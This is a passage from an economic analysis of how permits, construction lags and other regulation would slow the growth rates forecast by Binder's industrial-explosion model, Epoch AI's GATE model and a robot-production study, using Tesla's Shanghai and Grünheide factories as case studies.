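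Binder's explanation, that firms bought machinery to save labour, probably accounts for most of the older methods' advantage, and looser rules for a smaller part. Workplace-safety law protects workers, and a fully automated mill would have none, so the lack of machine guards and ventilation in 1947 would matter much less than the lack of chimney filters. Pollution equipment also cannot explain most of the decline in growth rates. To halve the maximum rate on its own, it would have to make up roughly half of all industrial plant, far more than anyone spends on it. Binder could test how much depends on looser rules by adding the cost of modern filters and treatment plants to the older tables and rerunning the program.

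Part 3 would still give fast growth even if every old method were illegal, with a doubling time of about six months at best. Binder's most reliable comparisons are for goods he can measure in physical units such as tons or kilowatt-hours. Using these comparisons and removing offices and other human facilities raises the growth rate from 0.88 to 1.12 and cuts the doubling time from nine and a half months to under seven and a half. A wider range of goods, better management and shorter-lived capital raise the rate to between 1.69 and 1.84, which gives a doubling time of four and a half to five months. The old methods matter mainly for the top of his range, where he has least confidence because the comparisons rely on inflation-adjusted sales instead of tons.

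### No waiting for permission

Part 3 removes approval time and also cuts building times to the fastest anyone has demonstrated, with robot crews working day and night and large sections built off-site. Part 1 implicitly leaves out approval time too, because its construction times exclude the months or years before building starts.

Binder keeps only physical limits. Concrete takes time to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and a new chip factory needs months to raise the share of its chips that work. The model allows two weeks for precast concrete products to cure even in the fastest scenario, but no time for the environmental review of the factory that uses them.

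Binder also leaves out order backlogs. A buyer may wait years for a large power transformer, but manufacturing one takes about three months, and he counts only the three months. This makes sense for an economy growing steadily at its maximum rate, because transformer makers would expand along with everything else and the queue would not build up. The same reasoning does not apply to public agencies such as permit offices, which grow when legislatures give them money, regardless of industrial output. The model also omits the wait for a grid connection, which is partly a backlog and partly a legal process.

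AI could speed up much of this work. It could draft an application in an hour, and an agency using AI could check it almost as quickly. But some delays exist because the law gives other people time to respond. A major new source of air pollution in the United States usually needs a federal permit, and the public must have at least 30 days to comment on a draft permit, which would take up a quarter of a four-month doubling time. Opponents can then appeal. AI does not shorten the comment period, so eliminating regulatory time would require lawmakers to change the rules. Binder attributes the change to AI, but it is a political assumption.

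Outright prohibitions have no place in the equations either, and Binder takes them up only in prose.

### Annual doubling under "heavy regulation"

Binder discussed the series with Fin Moorhouse on Forethought's podcast in July 2026. In the episode summary, Moorhouse described the main result as roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". Whether the model supports this depends on which kind of regulation he meant.

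If heavy regulation means high compliance costs, the claim has good support. The United States of 2017 was heavily regulated by historical standards, and the data include the equipment its firms bought to meet the rules. If new rules made every factory, machine and power line 25% more expensive, and 8% of plant wore out each year, Binder's emergency rate of 0.79, which includes robots and computing, would fall to about 0.62. The economy would still double in about thirteen and a half months. If the rules doubled the cost of all plant, the rate would fall to about 0.36 and the doubling time would be nearly two years. These figures exclude mining costs, construction time and consumption.

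Binder's series does not support the claim that annual doubling would survive slow permits, because Part 1 includes no approval time and Part 3 explicitly removes it. The claim also fails for bans, because an economy that forbids automated factories does not reach the starting point of the calculation.

Binder calls his Part 1 estimate conservative, and it is conservative about engineering, because it assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots that replace workers. Part 3, however, sets approval time to zero, the most favourable assumption possible.

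## How much doubling times change when legal delay is added

Binder's model includes construction lag, the wait before a new plant starts producing, but has no term for permits. The first post of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how lags of up to two years affect doubling times. A simple formula extends the results to the five or ten years a mine or power line can take, and the histories of two Tesla factories help show which delays are realistic.

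### Construction lags of up to two years

The model treats a lag as an increase in the capital a new plant needs. Materials that a builder commits L years before the plant opens could have gone into plant that was already working and multiplying at a rate g, so the model multiplies the capital needed by e^(gL). For a firm that pays 5% a year for its capital, a two-year lag adds about 10% to the cost. In an economy growing at 0.49 a year, the same lag multiplies the cost by 2.7. Higher costs slow growth, and slower growth reduces the effect of the lag, so the program repeats the calculation until the growth rate settles.

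Binder gives structures and equipment separate lags. These are his growth rates for plants running around the clock, including the cost of robots and computing, with the doubling times they imply:

| Lag on structures | Growth rate, no equipment lag | Doubling time | Growth rate, half-year equipment lag | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.88 years | 0.64 | 1.1 years |
| 3 months | 0.73 | 0.95 years | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
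| 6 months | 0.68 | 1.0 years | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 1.2 years | 0.54 | 1.3 years |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 1.4 years | 0.46 | 1.5 years |

Builders commit materials gradually, so the average ton of steel waits for only about half the construction period. A two-year lag therefore describes a building that takes four years. Binder's headline rates assume lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment, which allows a year to build each structure.

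Binder concludes that "no combination of resource constraints or construction lags can close the gap" between his results and the few per cent a year that most economists expect. This is clearly right for the lags in his table, where even the slowest growth rate is 0.46 a year. But the table covers only construction time, and its longest lag is two years.

### The first doubling

A lag adds much more to the doubling time during the transition from today's economy, which Binder models separately. He assumes that consumption stays at today's level, everything else is reinvested, and all plants run around the clock. Energy output then takes 2.4 years to double for the first time if new plants start operating immediately, 4.1 years if all new plants have a half-year lag, and 5.6 years if the lag is one year.

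A one-year lag therefore adds more than three years to the first doubling, probably because the economy has to expand in sequence. More power stations require more turbines and steel, which require more machine tools, so the lag recurs at each step. The lag adds much less to the second doubling, which takes 1.4 years without it and 2.2 years with it. Slow permits would probably cause the most delay in the first few years, before the economy had built up its heavy industry.

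Binder reports that the time to double rises roughly linearly with the lag. If that trend continued past his longest case, a two-year lag would put the first doubling of energy output about nine years after full automation. The share of output consumed matters less. With a half-year lag, reinvesting 50% of output instead of nearly all of it delays the first doubling by only about two months.

### A formula for longer delays

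A model with only one kind of machine makes it possible to look at longer delays. Suppose that a stock of machines, K, produces new machines at a rate of a times K each year, and that each new machine starts work L years later. The stock then grows by whatever the stock of L years ago produced:

dK/dt = a × K(t − L)

If the stock grows steadily at rate g, it was smaller L years ago by a factor of e^(−gL). Dividing both sides by K gives:

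g = a × e^(−gL)

Binder uses the same toy model to explain why lags matter more at high growth rates. Because g is on both sides of the equation, it is easiest to solve by trial. With a = 0.79 and a one-year lag, a guess of 0.5 for g gives 0.48 on the right-hand side, and a guess of 0.48 gives 0.49. The solution is just under 0.49, for a doubling time of 1.4 years.

The formula agrees well with Binder's full 400-industry model where the two overlap. For a half-year lag on both structures and equipment, the formula gives a growth rate of 0.59 and the full model gives 0.58.

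The next table applies the formula to much longer lags than Binder considers, so the results are not his. The first column of doubling times starts from his rate of 0.79. The second starts from 2 a year, the top of his range for factories redesigned for robots. The third starts from a doubling time of one week, which Davidson and Hadshar think an advanced robot economy might reach.

| Lag on all new plant | Without delay, doubles in 10½ months | Without delay, doubles in 4 months | Without delay, doubles in 1 week |
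|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 years | 10 months | 3 months |
| 2 years | 1.9 years | 14 months | 5 months |
| 5 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 11 months |
| 10 years | 4.3 years | 3.1 years | 19 months |

An economy with a five-year lag can double in less than three years because the existing machines keep working while the new ones wait, so more machines enter the pipeline every day.

A fixed delay slows faster forecasts proportionally more. A five-year lag makes the doubling time about three times as long in the first case, nearly six times as long in the second and almost fifty times as long in the third. Without delay, the fastest of these economies doubles about 45 times as often as the slowest, but with a five-year lag it doubles only about three times as often. More productive machines fill the pipeline sooner, but everything in it still waits the full five years. With that lag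 and a rate of 2, making machines 10% more productive would raise the growth rate by less than 4%.

For a reader who accepts the lag, it matters less which engineering estimate is right. The estimated doubling times range from four months to a year, depending on factors such as the management gains in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate and the 1947 production methods in Binder's, but adding the lag changes that range to two to three years.

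The formula also gives the delay needed to produce a chosen growth rate g, which is the natural logarithm of a/g, divided by g. Slowing Binder's economy from 0.79 to 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, would take a lag of a little over four years. With a rate of 2, it would take nearly eight. Large mines and transmission lines often take that long. Slowing growth to today's 3% a year would take a lag of about 110 years, so delay alone could plausibly stop growth from being explosive but could not bring it down to normal.

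### Waiting for a permit and waiting for a building

All these figures treat legal delay as construction time, which usually overstates how much it slows growth. The formula assumes that firms have already committed the materials when the wait begins. With Binder's rate and a five-year lag, the economy would hold $2.30 of idle plant for every dollar of working plant. Firms would not buy machinery and leave it idle for five years while waiting for a permit. A firm waiting for a permit has usually paid only for surveys, drawings and perhaps an option on land, and it can spend the rest of its money on projects that already have permission.

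The effect of a wait therefore depends on when it comes. If a plant takes two years to build, its average lag is one year. A six-month wait before construction starts leaves almost no capital idle. A six-month wait for an operating licence after construction raises the average lag to a year and a half, because the firm has already paid for everything.

Firms can also apply early. A company that knew exactly what it would want to build in three years could file now and lose no time. The formula assumes that a company applies only for what it can afford on the day it applies. Real companies would fall somewhere between the two.

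Companies may change their plans while they wait for a permit. After Tesla applied to build a car factory at Grünheide, near Berlin, it altered the project several times, and the authorities had to put the documents on public display again in 2020 and 2021. In an economy that doubles every year, a three-year-old design would be three doublings out of date. A company could ask for a permit that covers a range of designs, but officials who have to set limits for each chimney need to know what it will emit.

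Approval dates are also hard to predict. In *Shovel Ready Projects and Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein find that American commercial building projects spend a long time in planning, and that this time varies greatly between projects. Planning includes design and finance as well as permits, so the law accounts for only part of the delay and its variation. But a company that cannot predict when permission will arrive must either order its machines late or risk having them sit idle.

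The most serious problem is volume. If output doubles every year and a decision takes three years, companies have to file today for the plants they will start in three years, when the economy will be eight times as large. The agency would receive applications for eight times as much construction as builders were doing at the time. Its pending files would cover three years of growth, during which the stock of plant would grow eightfold, so they would describe seven times as much plant as already existed. The amount of plant in new applications and in pending files would double every year.

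The Grünheide application shows the work involved. *Landesamt für Umwelt Brandenburg erteilt Genehmigung für Tesla-Fabrik in Grünheide (Mark)* (2022), a press release from Brandenburg's environment ministry, reports that the file had more than 23,700 pages in 66 binders. The state's environment agency had to consider 813 objections and statements from 15 authorities. Its decision was 536 pages long and set more than 400 conditions, including a limit for every stream of exhaust air.

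AI could do most of the reading and drafting. It would do less to shorten the public hearing, where officials, Tesla and objectors met in a town's civic hall from 23 September to 2 October 2020 to discuss 414 objections. Governments could also allow larger applications, so that eight times the construction need not require eight times the hearings. The agency's decision on Tesla covered a car plant, a battery plant and an aluminium foundry, which the environment minister described as a whole industrial area.

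But if the agency's capacity grows more slowly than industry, the wait lengthens beyond three years. The agency then limits growth as a quota would, although no legislature voted for one. If it could approve only a fixed amount of plant each year, growth would be linear. If its capacity rose by 10% a year, the part of the economy that needed its approval could not keep growing faster than that, and would take a little over seven years to double.

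### Delays, quotas and bans

A quota sets the growth rate directly. If a government let the number of robots rise by 20% a year, the stock would double every 3.8 years, however productive the factories became. The cap on robots in the AI Futures Project's Plan A is such a quota. To hold growth to 20% a year through delay alone, a government would need a lag of eight years in Binder's economy, 13 years if the undelayed rate were 2, and 29 years if robots could double in a week. It would therefore have to keep lengthening its procedures as the technology improved. Companies can also get around a delay, but not a quota, by filing early.

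A ban that governments later lift postpones growth once and leaves the later growth rate unchanged, whereas a delay in approving every new plant slows each round of expansion. In Binder's economy, the stock of plant would multiply about 2,700 times in ten years without any delay. It would multiply about 50 times with five years of prohibition followed by five years of unrestricted growth, and about 11 times with a five-year lag on every new plant and steady growth throughout. Over twenty years, if raw materials lasted that long, it would multiply about 140,000 times with the five-year ban and about 120 times with the lag.

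In his essay for AI Frontiers, Binder calls a few years of slow adoption by businesses "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over whether AI that can do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is a fair description of a delay that happens once, but not of one that recurs with every new factory.

### Shanghai and Grünheide

Binder takes about six months as current best practice for building a large industrial plant. His example is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which he says took 168 days to build. Those are working days, which at five days a week come to nearly eight months, although Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019), like Binder, calls it about six. Bloomberg Businessweek traces the figure to the state news agency Xinhua, which counted from the permits to the electricity connection. Caixin Global's *The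 Building of Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory* (2021) also gives 168 work days. Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) gives ten months from breaking ground to being ready for production.

The mistake makes little difference to Binder's results. Ten months of building instead of six would raise the average lag on structures from three months to five, which would lower the growth rate from 0.73 to about 0.70. He already allows a year in his headline rates. It matters more that the 168 days exclude much of the legal work, which came before them.

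Xinhua's *Tesla Breaks Ground on Gigafactory in Shanghai* (2019) reports that Tesla signed an agreement with the city in July 2018 and won approval in October to use an 86-hectare site in Lingang, an industrial district. The construction permit took effect on 29 December, according to the electric-car news site Teslarati, and work began on 7 January 2019. The approvals therefore took less than six months, and the authorities had tried hard to speed them up. Caixin Global's *Tesla Charges Into China* (2019) describes a city task force for the project and regulators who wanted to cut the approval period to five months.

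China had also changed its rules to allow foreign carmakers to set up wholly owned subsidiaries, and Tesla was the first to benefit. Under the old rules, it could not have built this factory on these terms. An analyst at the research firm Morningstar told Bloomberg Businessweek that he was surprised by "how little time it took for the regulatory process".

Inspectors approved the first phase of construction on 19 August 2019, according to *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Wraps Up First Phase on Path to Finish Line* (Liao, 2019). By October the plant was making cars on a trial basis, but Tesla still needed a manufacturing licence before it could increase production and deliver them. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Secures Manufacturing License for Gigafactory 3* (2019) reported in mid-November that Tesla had received the licence. Waiting at this stage was expensive because the whole plant was ready, but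 the wait lasted only weeks. Tesla delivered the first cars to its own employees in December, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *China-made Tesla Model Y Project was officially launched in Shanghai*. The process took 17 months from agreement to first deliveries.

At Grünheide, the final permit alone took longer than that. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced the factory on 12 November 2019, and the approval procedure opened on 3 January 2020. The environment agency issued the final permit on 4 March 2022, 843 days (nearly 28 months) after the announcement, according to *Landesumweltamt erteilt Genehmigungsbescheid für Tesla-Autofabrik* (2022), a statement by Brandenburg's State Chancellery. Tesla had hoped to open the plant by July 2021, as it told a German court in a written submission.

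The state government strongly wanted the factory. It set up a task force under the state premier ten days after the announcement, and the group met 26 times before Tesla got its permit. Officials also let Tesla start building in spring 2020, long before deciding whether to approve the plant. German law allows this if the company accepts the risk, and the agency issued 19 such permissions. The last was dated 7 January 2022, according to a letter from Tesla to the agency (Tesla 2022). By then Tesla had put up most of the buildings, installed much of the machinery and tested it by making car bodies. The permissions allowed up to 2,000 of these.

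Tesla caused some of the delay. It added the battery plant after the procedure had begun, so the public had to be given another chance to object, and it filed its last documents only in December 2021. The agency decided less than three months later. The project was also larger than the first phase in Shanghai. Differences between the projects therefore explain part of the gap between the two cases, and the legal systems explain only part of it.

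It is still useful to ask how fast Binder's economy would grow if builders and officials treated every new plant like one of these two. The estimates below combine his lag table with the one-sector formula:

- If every plant went as in Shanghai, with approvals finished early and ten months of building, the economy would double in about a year.
- If every plant went as in Grünheide, with two years between the start of building and the final permit, it would double in 1.2 to 1.3 years.
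- If every plant went as in Grünheide but without the early permissions, each would wait 26 months for a permit and then take about 15 months to build. The economy would double in about 2.2 years, unless companies applied before they could afford to build.

On these estimates, the early permissions matter more than the speed of the review. They let Tesla build during the 26-month review rather than after it, which in Binder's economy would save about a year on every doubling. They also moved the risk to the company, which would have had to clear the site if the agency had refused the permit. A company whose factory could pay for itself in a year or two would probably be willing to take that risk. Opponents might object to early building, since an agency finds it hard to refuse a permit for a factory that is already standing.

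All three estimates represent a government that favors the project. Both governments set up task forces for Tesla. A copper mine or a power line that crosses several counties may have no such help, so the five- and ten-year rows in the formula's table are a better guide to an economy that has to wait for mines and power lines.

### How far a building record reflects the law

Binder's third post combines zero approval time with the fastest demonstrated building times. He uses those times as benchmarks and lists the physical limits separately, but a record like Shanghai's partly reflects local rules. The city provided a large site in an industrial district, a state-owned company connected the power, and state-owned banks lent the money. A builder who has to buy land from forty owners or wait in a queue for a grid connection cannot match that time with better engineering. Most cities also require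 official consent for night work because of the noise.

The two assumptions in Binder's fastest scenario therefore belong together. A government that approves plants immediately might well see them built in eight months, but it would be a mistake to assume the same speed under ordinary permitting.

Robots might also beat the record set by the human crews who built the Shanghai plant. A second Tesla factory in the same district, which makes large batteries, gives some idea of how much time could be saved without robots. The district's administration, Lin-gang Special Area (2024), expected construction to take seven months from the ground-breaking on 23 May 2024. That is faster than the first plant, but the project was much cheaper, so it isn't clear that five more years of experience had made building quicker.

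Approvals did get quicker. CCPIT's *Tesla secures major construction permit* (2024), from China's trade-promotion council, reports that the battery factory received its construction permit less than three months after Tesla signed an agreement with the local government. The first plant had needed more than five months. The comparison somewhat overstates the speedup, because officials had started work before the agreement. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *New Tesla Shanghai energy storage factory gets go-ahead* (2024) says that the project had been using a new package of simplified approvals since the previous December. But an industrial explosion would need this kind of early filing, and it seems to have worked in this case.

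Experience helped much less in Brandenburg. Tesla applied on 15 March 2023 to expand its Grünheide plant (Tesla, 2023), and the application went to the same agency that had approved the original plant. The first partial permit for the expansion is dated 15 October 2024, 19 months later (*Genehmigungsbescheid*, 2024). An economy that doubled every year would have tripled in size in that time.

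## Epoch AI's growth models and robot forecast

Calculations with lags show how much a given delay would slow growth, but not whether governments would impose it. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI and models its economic effects, has worked on both questions. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu, then at Epoch, judged how likely regulation was to prevent explosive growth. In 2025 Epoch released GATE, a simulation of an economy that AI gradually automates, and in 2026 it published a forecast of robot production. None of this work has a variable for permits or bans, so it accounts for law only through judgement, the cost of investing quickly, or past growth rates.

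### How likely regulation is to stop explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu took the regulatory objection seriously because the best AI systems had come to depend on enormous amounts of data and computing power. A large data centre is easy to find, and a strict reading of copyright law could cut off much of the data. They also thought a visible failure of a misaligned AI system, one that acts against its makers' intentions, might scare governments into acting.

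They weigh this against the economic and military value of the technology, which would tempt every government to allow it, and the falling cost of building it. A law could, for example, cover every training run above 10^27 arithmetic operations, about the scale at which they thought rules would be enforceable for some time. Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every 9 or 16 months, according to the two estimates they cite. After ten years, a system of the same ability would need 180 to 10,000 times less computation, and the law would no longer cover it.

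The cost argument applies to AI systems but not to factories. Better algorithms can shrink a training run until it fits in an ordinary office, but a steelworks would still be large and need a grid connection. Inspectors could therefore find the factories of an industrial explosion long after losing track of the software running them.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than nuclear power regulation, because the incentive to cheat is closer to that for weapons. Arms control is imperfect, as they say, but eighty years after the first test only nine of the world's nearly two hundred states have nuclear weapons. A similar regime for robots would keep them out of most countries, but it would not prevent an industrial explosion in the countries that went ahead, and a few large ones could push world growth past 30% a year.

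Erdil and Besiroglu's historical example is England, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and people anyway, and Parliament eventually gave up. This is good evidence that a government cannot easily keep a valuable technology from its rivals, but weaker evidence about factory law, because England never tried to restrict the machines at home. The Factory Acts are probably a closer precedent. From 1833, inspectors enforced limits on children's hours in textile mills, and the industry kept growing. That supports their conclusion, though the Acts were far milder than a ban.

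Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth, which on their scale means a probability of 10–33%. They give four other objections the same probability: inputs such as land that cannot grow with the economy, slow automation, the difficulty of aligning AI, and faulty growth statistics. They give the remaining four 1–10%. If all nine objections were independent, the chance that none would block explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 33–66% if AI can do most human work this century. They justify the higher range by arguing that the objections are correlated, since very capable AI would find ways around most bottlenecks.

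This seems right for a copper shortage or a hard research problem. It fits regulation less well, because better engineering does not make a prohibited factory legal, though AI could help firms comply or lobby. The chance of a legal block should therefore fall less than the chances of the other obstacles as AI improves.

Erdil and Besiroglu name regulation among their main uncertainties because there is little evidence about its effects. Few technologies, if any, could have raised output tenfold, so there is little precedent for how governments would treat one that could. They leave open whether delays depend on a technology's value and whether governments have often blocked innovations on this scale for decades. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary for general readers, lists regulation among the strongest arguments against explosive growth, alongside slow automation and the difficulty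 of alignment.

An appendix to the review contains an equation for slow investment that could also represent legal delay. If an economy would grow at rate r without delay, and investment takes 1/η years on average to become working capital, it grows at:

g = (η/2) × (√(1 + 4r/η) − 1)

When η equals r, growth falls to 62% of what it would have been. Erdil and Besiroglu think this reduction is small enough to ignore beside their other uncertainties. That is fair for a forecast far above their 30% threshold for explosive growth, but not for one close to it. With an average delay of two and a half years, an economy that would otherwise grow 40% a year grows only 25%, which is below the threshold.

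The equation gives faster growth than a fixed lag does, because it spreads the delays out, so some projects finish almost immediately and start to compound. At Binder's rate of 0.79 with a five-year delay, it gives growth of 0.31 a year, compared with 0.24 for a lag of exactly five years.

Both men also worked on GATE, a model whose 2025 paper still omits legal limits on automation, leaving them for a later version. That year they left Epoch to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they now have a commercial interest in the question.

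### How GATE turns computing power into growth

GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop with three parts:

- **Compute.** Investment buys chips and pays for research that improves chips and algorithms. The model combines these into "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it.
- **Automation.** Some of the effective compute trains AI systems. Once the largest training run passes a threshold, each further tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do everything.
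- **Production.** The rest of the compute runs "digital workers", which do the automated tasks while people do the others. Part of the output then pays for more chips, research and ordinary capital.

An imaginary planner decides how to divide output each year to maximize the value of long-run consumption. The tasks complement one another, so those still done by people limit total output.

At its default settings, the model gives world growth of 23% in 2027, a rate that would double output in a little over three years. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, puts the recent average at about 3%, and by late 2026 nothing suggested that growth was about to rise sevenfold. Potlogea and Ho (2025), two of the model's researchers, call the figure "extremely unlikely" in *AI and explosive growth redux*. The economists Benzell and Fradkin put its chances at about one in a thousand in *Techno-prophets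 try macroeconomics*. Fradkin's reasons include the housing stock, unresolved political conflicts and clinical trials, and law plays a large part in all three.

The model's investment figures are even further from reality. Potlogea and Ho report that the planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest actual commitments, was for $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may hold back because they expect regulatory barriers or punitive taxes, but they list several other explanations and can't identify the main one. Yafah Edelman, Epoch's head of data, gives a simpler explanation on an Epoch AI podcast. She thinks investors spend some multiple of what AI already earns, perhaps ten times, and don't bet on full automation in advance.

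### What slows growth in GATE

The main limit on physical expansion in GATE is an adjustment cost, which makes fast investment more expensive than slow investment. For ordinary capital, adding a share x to the existing stock within a year costs x + x²/2 of the stock's value at the default setting. Adding 30% therefore costs 34.5% of the stock's value, a surcharge of about 15%, and doubling the stock costs 150%. The surcharge is much larger for chips. By the paper's equation, doubling the world's stock of computing hardware in a year would cost ten times the normal price.

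The paper's description of its capital setting makes the setting look stricter than it is. According to the description, an economy that invests an amount equal to its whole capital stock in one year loses around 70% of the money to adjustment costs. Under the paper's equation, about 73% becomes capital and 27% is lost.

Research also gets harder as technology improves, chips wear out at about 30% a year, and heat eventually limits how much computing the planet can support. Users can switch on three further frictions: the planner undervalues research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. With all three on, Potlogea and Ho still find growth of 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and explosive growth around full automation.

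None of these settings stands for law. The paper suggests that users could mimic regulation by capping training runs or taxing hardware, and it names rules protecting occupations such as lawyers and judges as a possible later addition. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Not Feeling the AGI* that a model without regulatory, legal and social friction leaves out the questions that matter most. A user could still give several of the existing settings a legal meaning, with some loss of accuracy:

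| Setting | Law it could represent | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment cost of capital | Compliance costs and slow permits | The planner can always pay to go faster |
| Cap on training runs | A limit on powerful AI | More computing when the AI runs can offset part of the cap |
| Tax on hardware | A levy on chips | Factories and power plants escape it |
| Fixed supply of land or resources | Zoning that releases no new sites | The supply never grows, even slowly |
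| Investor uncertainty | Fear of a future ban | The ban never comes |

The fixed supply of land has the strongest effect of these on long-run growth, but it is off by default. At its highest setting, doubling all labour and capital would raise output by only 62%, so growth would slow as the economy expanded. A planning system that refused to rezone farmland would have a somewhat similar effect, although real builders could use the same land more intensively.

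Modeling investors' uncertainty can show how a possible law might discourage investment before anyone passes it. Potlogea and Ho had their model's planner assume a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, and also made it undervalue research. Together these changes cut initial spending on AI from 24% to 15% of world output. A user could read the 50% as the chance that a law halts automation at that level. But in the model AI always goes on to automate every task and investment recovers, so the setting can't show what an actual ban would do.

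Even the default adjustment costs include some effects of past law. Epoch based the figure for capital partly on British data from 1970 to 2000, when firms had to deal with planning rules. The figure for chips draws on 635 semiconductor plants that companies started between 1990 and 2020. These took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from construction to production, depending on the region. Those times would include inspections during construction but not approvals before it. A user who raised the adjustment cost to allow for regulation would therefore count some legal delay twice and still miss the part before construction.

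GATE also has no robots. It assumes that AI without a body can replace human workers in every task, which Epoch acknowledges in its announcement is unrealistic. The model therefore cannot represent rules about where a robot factory may be built or how it must protect its neighbours. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, takes robots into account on the podcast with Edelman. He expects growth in advanced economies to rise from about 2% to about 4% a year by 2030, and perhaps to 10% once AI can do all cognitive work, around 2034. He thinks anything much faster would require robots, which take longer to build.

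### How fast robot production could grow

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how quickly manufacturers could increase production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It assumes that ordinary engineers and workers run the factories and mostly sets aside robots building robots, so its forecast covers the years before an industrial explosion gets going.

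They start with current output and how fast it has been growing:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière give little weight to the growth figure for humanoid robots, because output started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The slow growth of robotic arms probably reflects a mature market rather than a limit on what factories could make.

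Binder compares his own results with this study's projection that a surge in demand might bring the doubling time for mature types of robot to between 10 and 16 months. None of these types as a whole has grown that fast in recent years, although some products within them have, such as robotic lawn mowers. Denain and Rivière based the projection on yearly growth before and after the start of earlier emergencies. American fighter production, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by between 1.4 and 2.2. Output of wheeled robots now grows about 1.22-fold a year, so the same boost would raise this to between 1.7-fold and 2.7-fold, for a doubling time of 8 to 16 months.

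These cases bring wartime law into the forecast. The American government could order car makers to produce tanks and could ration steel to everyone else. Denain and Rivière recognize that a government at war can redirect whole industries, but point out that demand for robots that replace workers could be far larger than demand for any of these products. A peacetime boom might bring stronger demand, but governments would not have emergency powers unless legislatures granted them. The speedup also varied widely, from only about 1.2 times for small drones for the war in Ukraine to more than four times for American synthetic rubber.

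### New factories and precision gears

Denain and Rivière think a determined company could build a robot factory in China in 6 to 9 months, though 10 to 12 months is more usual there. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant takes 6 to 10 months in the United States, so Western firms could avoid most of the wait that way.

They do not mention permits. Their main example is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which they say went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, so the figure leaves out the approvals that came first. They also don't explain the gap in construction speed between China and the West. The reasons probably include law, but also construction crews with more recent practice and suppliers close by.

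If the average machine waits half the construction time before it starts work, the one-sector formula and Binder's rate of 0.79 give a doubling time of 1.1 years with nine-month factories and 1.4 years with two-year factories. The difference would be larger during the first few years, as in Binder's model of the transition.

Parts could also limit production, especially precision reducers, the gearboxes that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Each humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year. That would be enough for 500,000 humanoids if humanoid makers bought them all. If humanoid production kept doubling at its recent rate, it would reach that limit in about two and a half years.

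The ceiling can rise because reducers need precise machining but not the clean rooms of a chip plant. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and again by 2030 on current plans, and a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. Allowing for both reducers and factories, they think yearly output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable if demand surges at the end of 2027, and 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively.

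Epoch AI estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would take only about 20 assembly plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. A government that wanted these plants could set up a special task force for each one, as Shanghai and Brandenburg did for Tesla. Doing the same for the many smaller suppliers of motors, gears and metals would be much harder.

Trade law could affect those suppliers before planning law does, since the fastest-growing reducer makers are in China. In April 2025, China began to require export licences for some rare-earth magnets, which robot motors use. Elon Musk said this was affecting production of Tesla's humanoid robot.

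### Past growth includes past law

A forecast that extends past growth includes no figure for regulation, but it assumes that the legal conditions behind that growth will continue. For robots, those conditions are largely Chinese. Unitree, a Chinese company, makes about 40% of the world's quadruped robots, and Chinese industrial expansion drove the growth in robotic arms during the 2010s. China's robot output in those years depended on how quickly officials released land and connected factories to the grid, as well as on cheap credit, dense supply networks and demand. Production figures alone cannot show how much each factor contributed.

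A trend measured in China already includes some permit delay, so adding a separate delay would partly double-count it. Applying the same trend to Germany without an added delay would be too optimistic if approvals take longer there. A forecaster could estimate the difference by comparing how long similar factories in several countries take from first application to first product. Denain and Rivière compare only construction times.

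The trend also becomes less reliable as growth speeds up. A six-month wait for approval would hardly show in the production figures of a company whose output doubles every three and a half years, because the company can apply well ahead. The same wait would take up more than half of a ten-month doubling. A legal delay that would matter in an industrial explosion can therefore be hard to see in production figures from a period of slow growth.

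Past growth in one industry is also a poor guide to growth in industries that face different rules. A vacuum cleaner factory can rent space in an industrial park, while a copper mine may need years of environmental review. Ukraine's drone makers increased production from small workshops without first building large factories, so their growth is weak evidence of how fast steelworks could grow.

The law affects some robots mainly by restricting how they can be used. Denain and Rivière project about 312 million drones in 2031 by extending current trends, and consider this plausible if pilot schemes in areas such as delivery succeed. Those schemes need aviation authorities to let drones fly over people and out of their operators' sight. A refusal would reduce drone production without delaying any factories.

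### An eighteen-month permit, three ways

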